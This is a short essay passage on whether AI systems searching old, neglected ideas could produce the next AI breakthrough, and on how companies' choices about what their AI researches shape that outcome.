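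The history of AI offers some evidence that this kind of search could find a breakthrough. AlexNet, the transformer and reasoning models all relied on ideas that researchers already had. An AI that read everything in the field and tried neglected ideas in new combinations might find the next breakthrough without exceptional insight. But those earlier ideas look obvious partly because we know which ones worked. In 2011 a researcher would have seen many neglected methods, most of which still haven't led to a breakthrough.

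Whether AI systems make the missing discoveries also depends on what companies ask them to look for. Anthropic needs its next model to be better than its last, so much of its AI's work probably goes into improving methods it already uses. Such improvements can raise scores on well-specified tasks twice as fast as before without making a new approach to learning more likely. A company could instead assign thousands of copies of its AI to research continual learning or Byrnes's brain-like methods, but it would have to take chips away from work that is already producing improvements.
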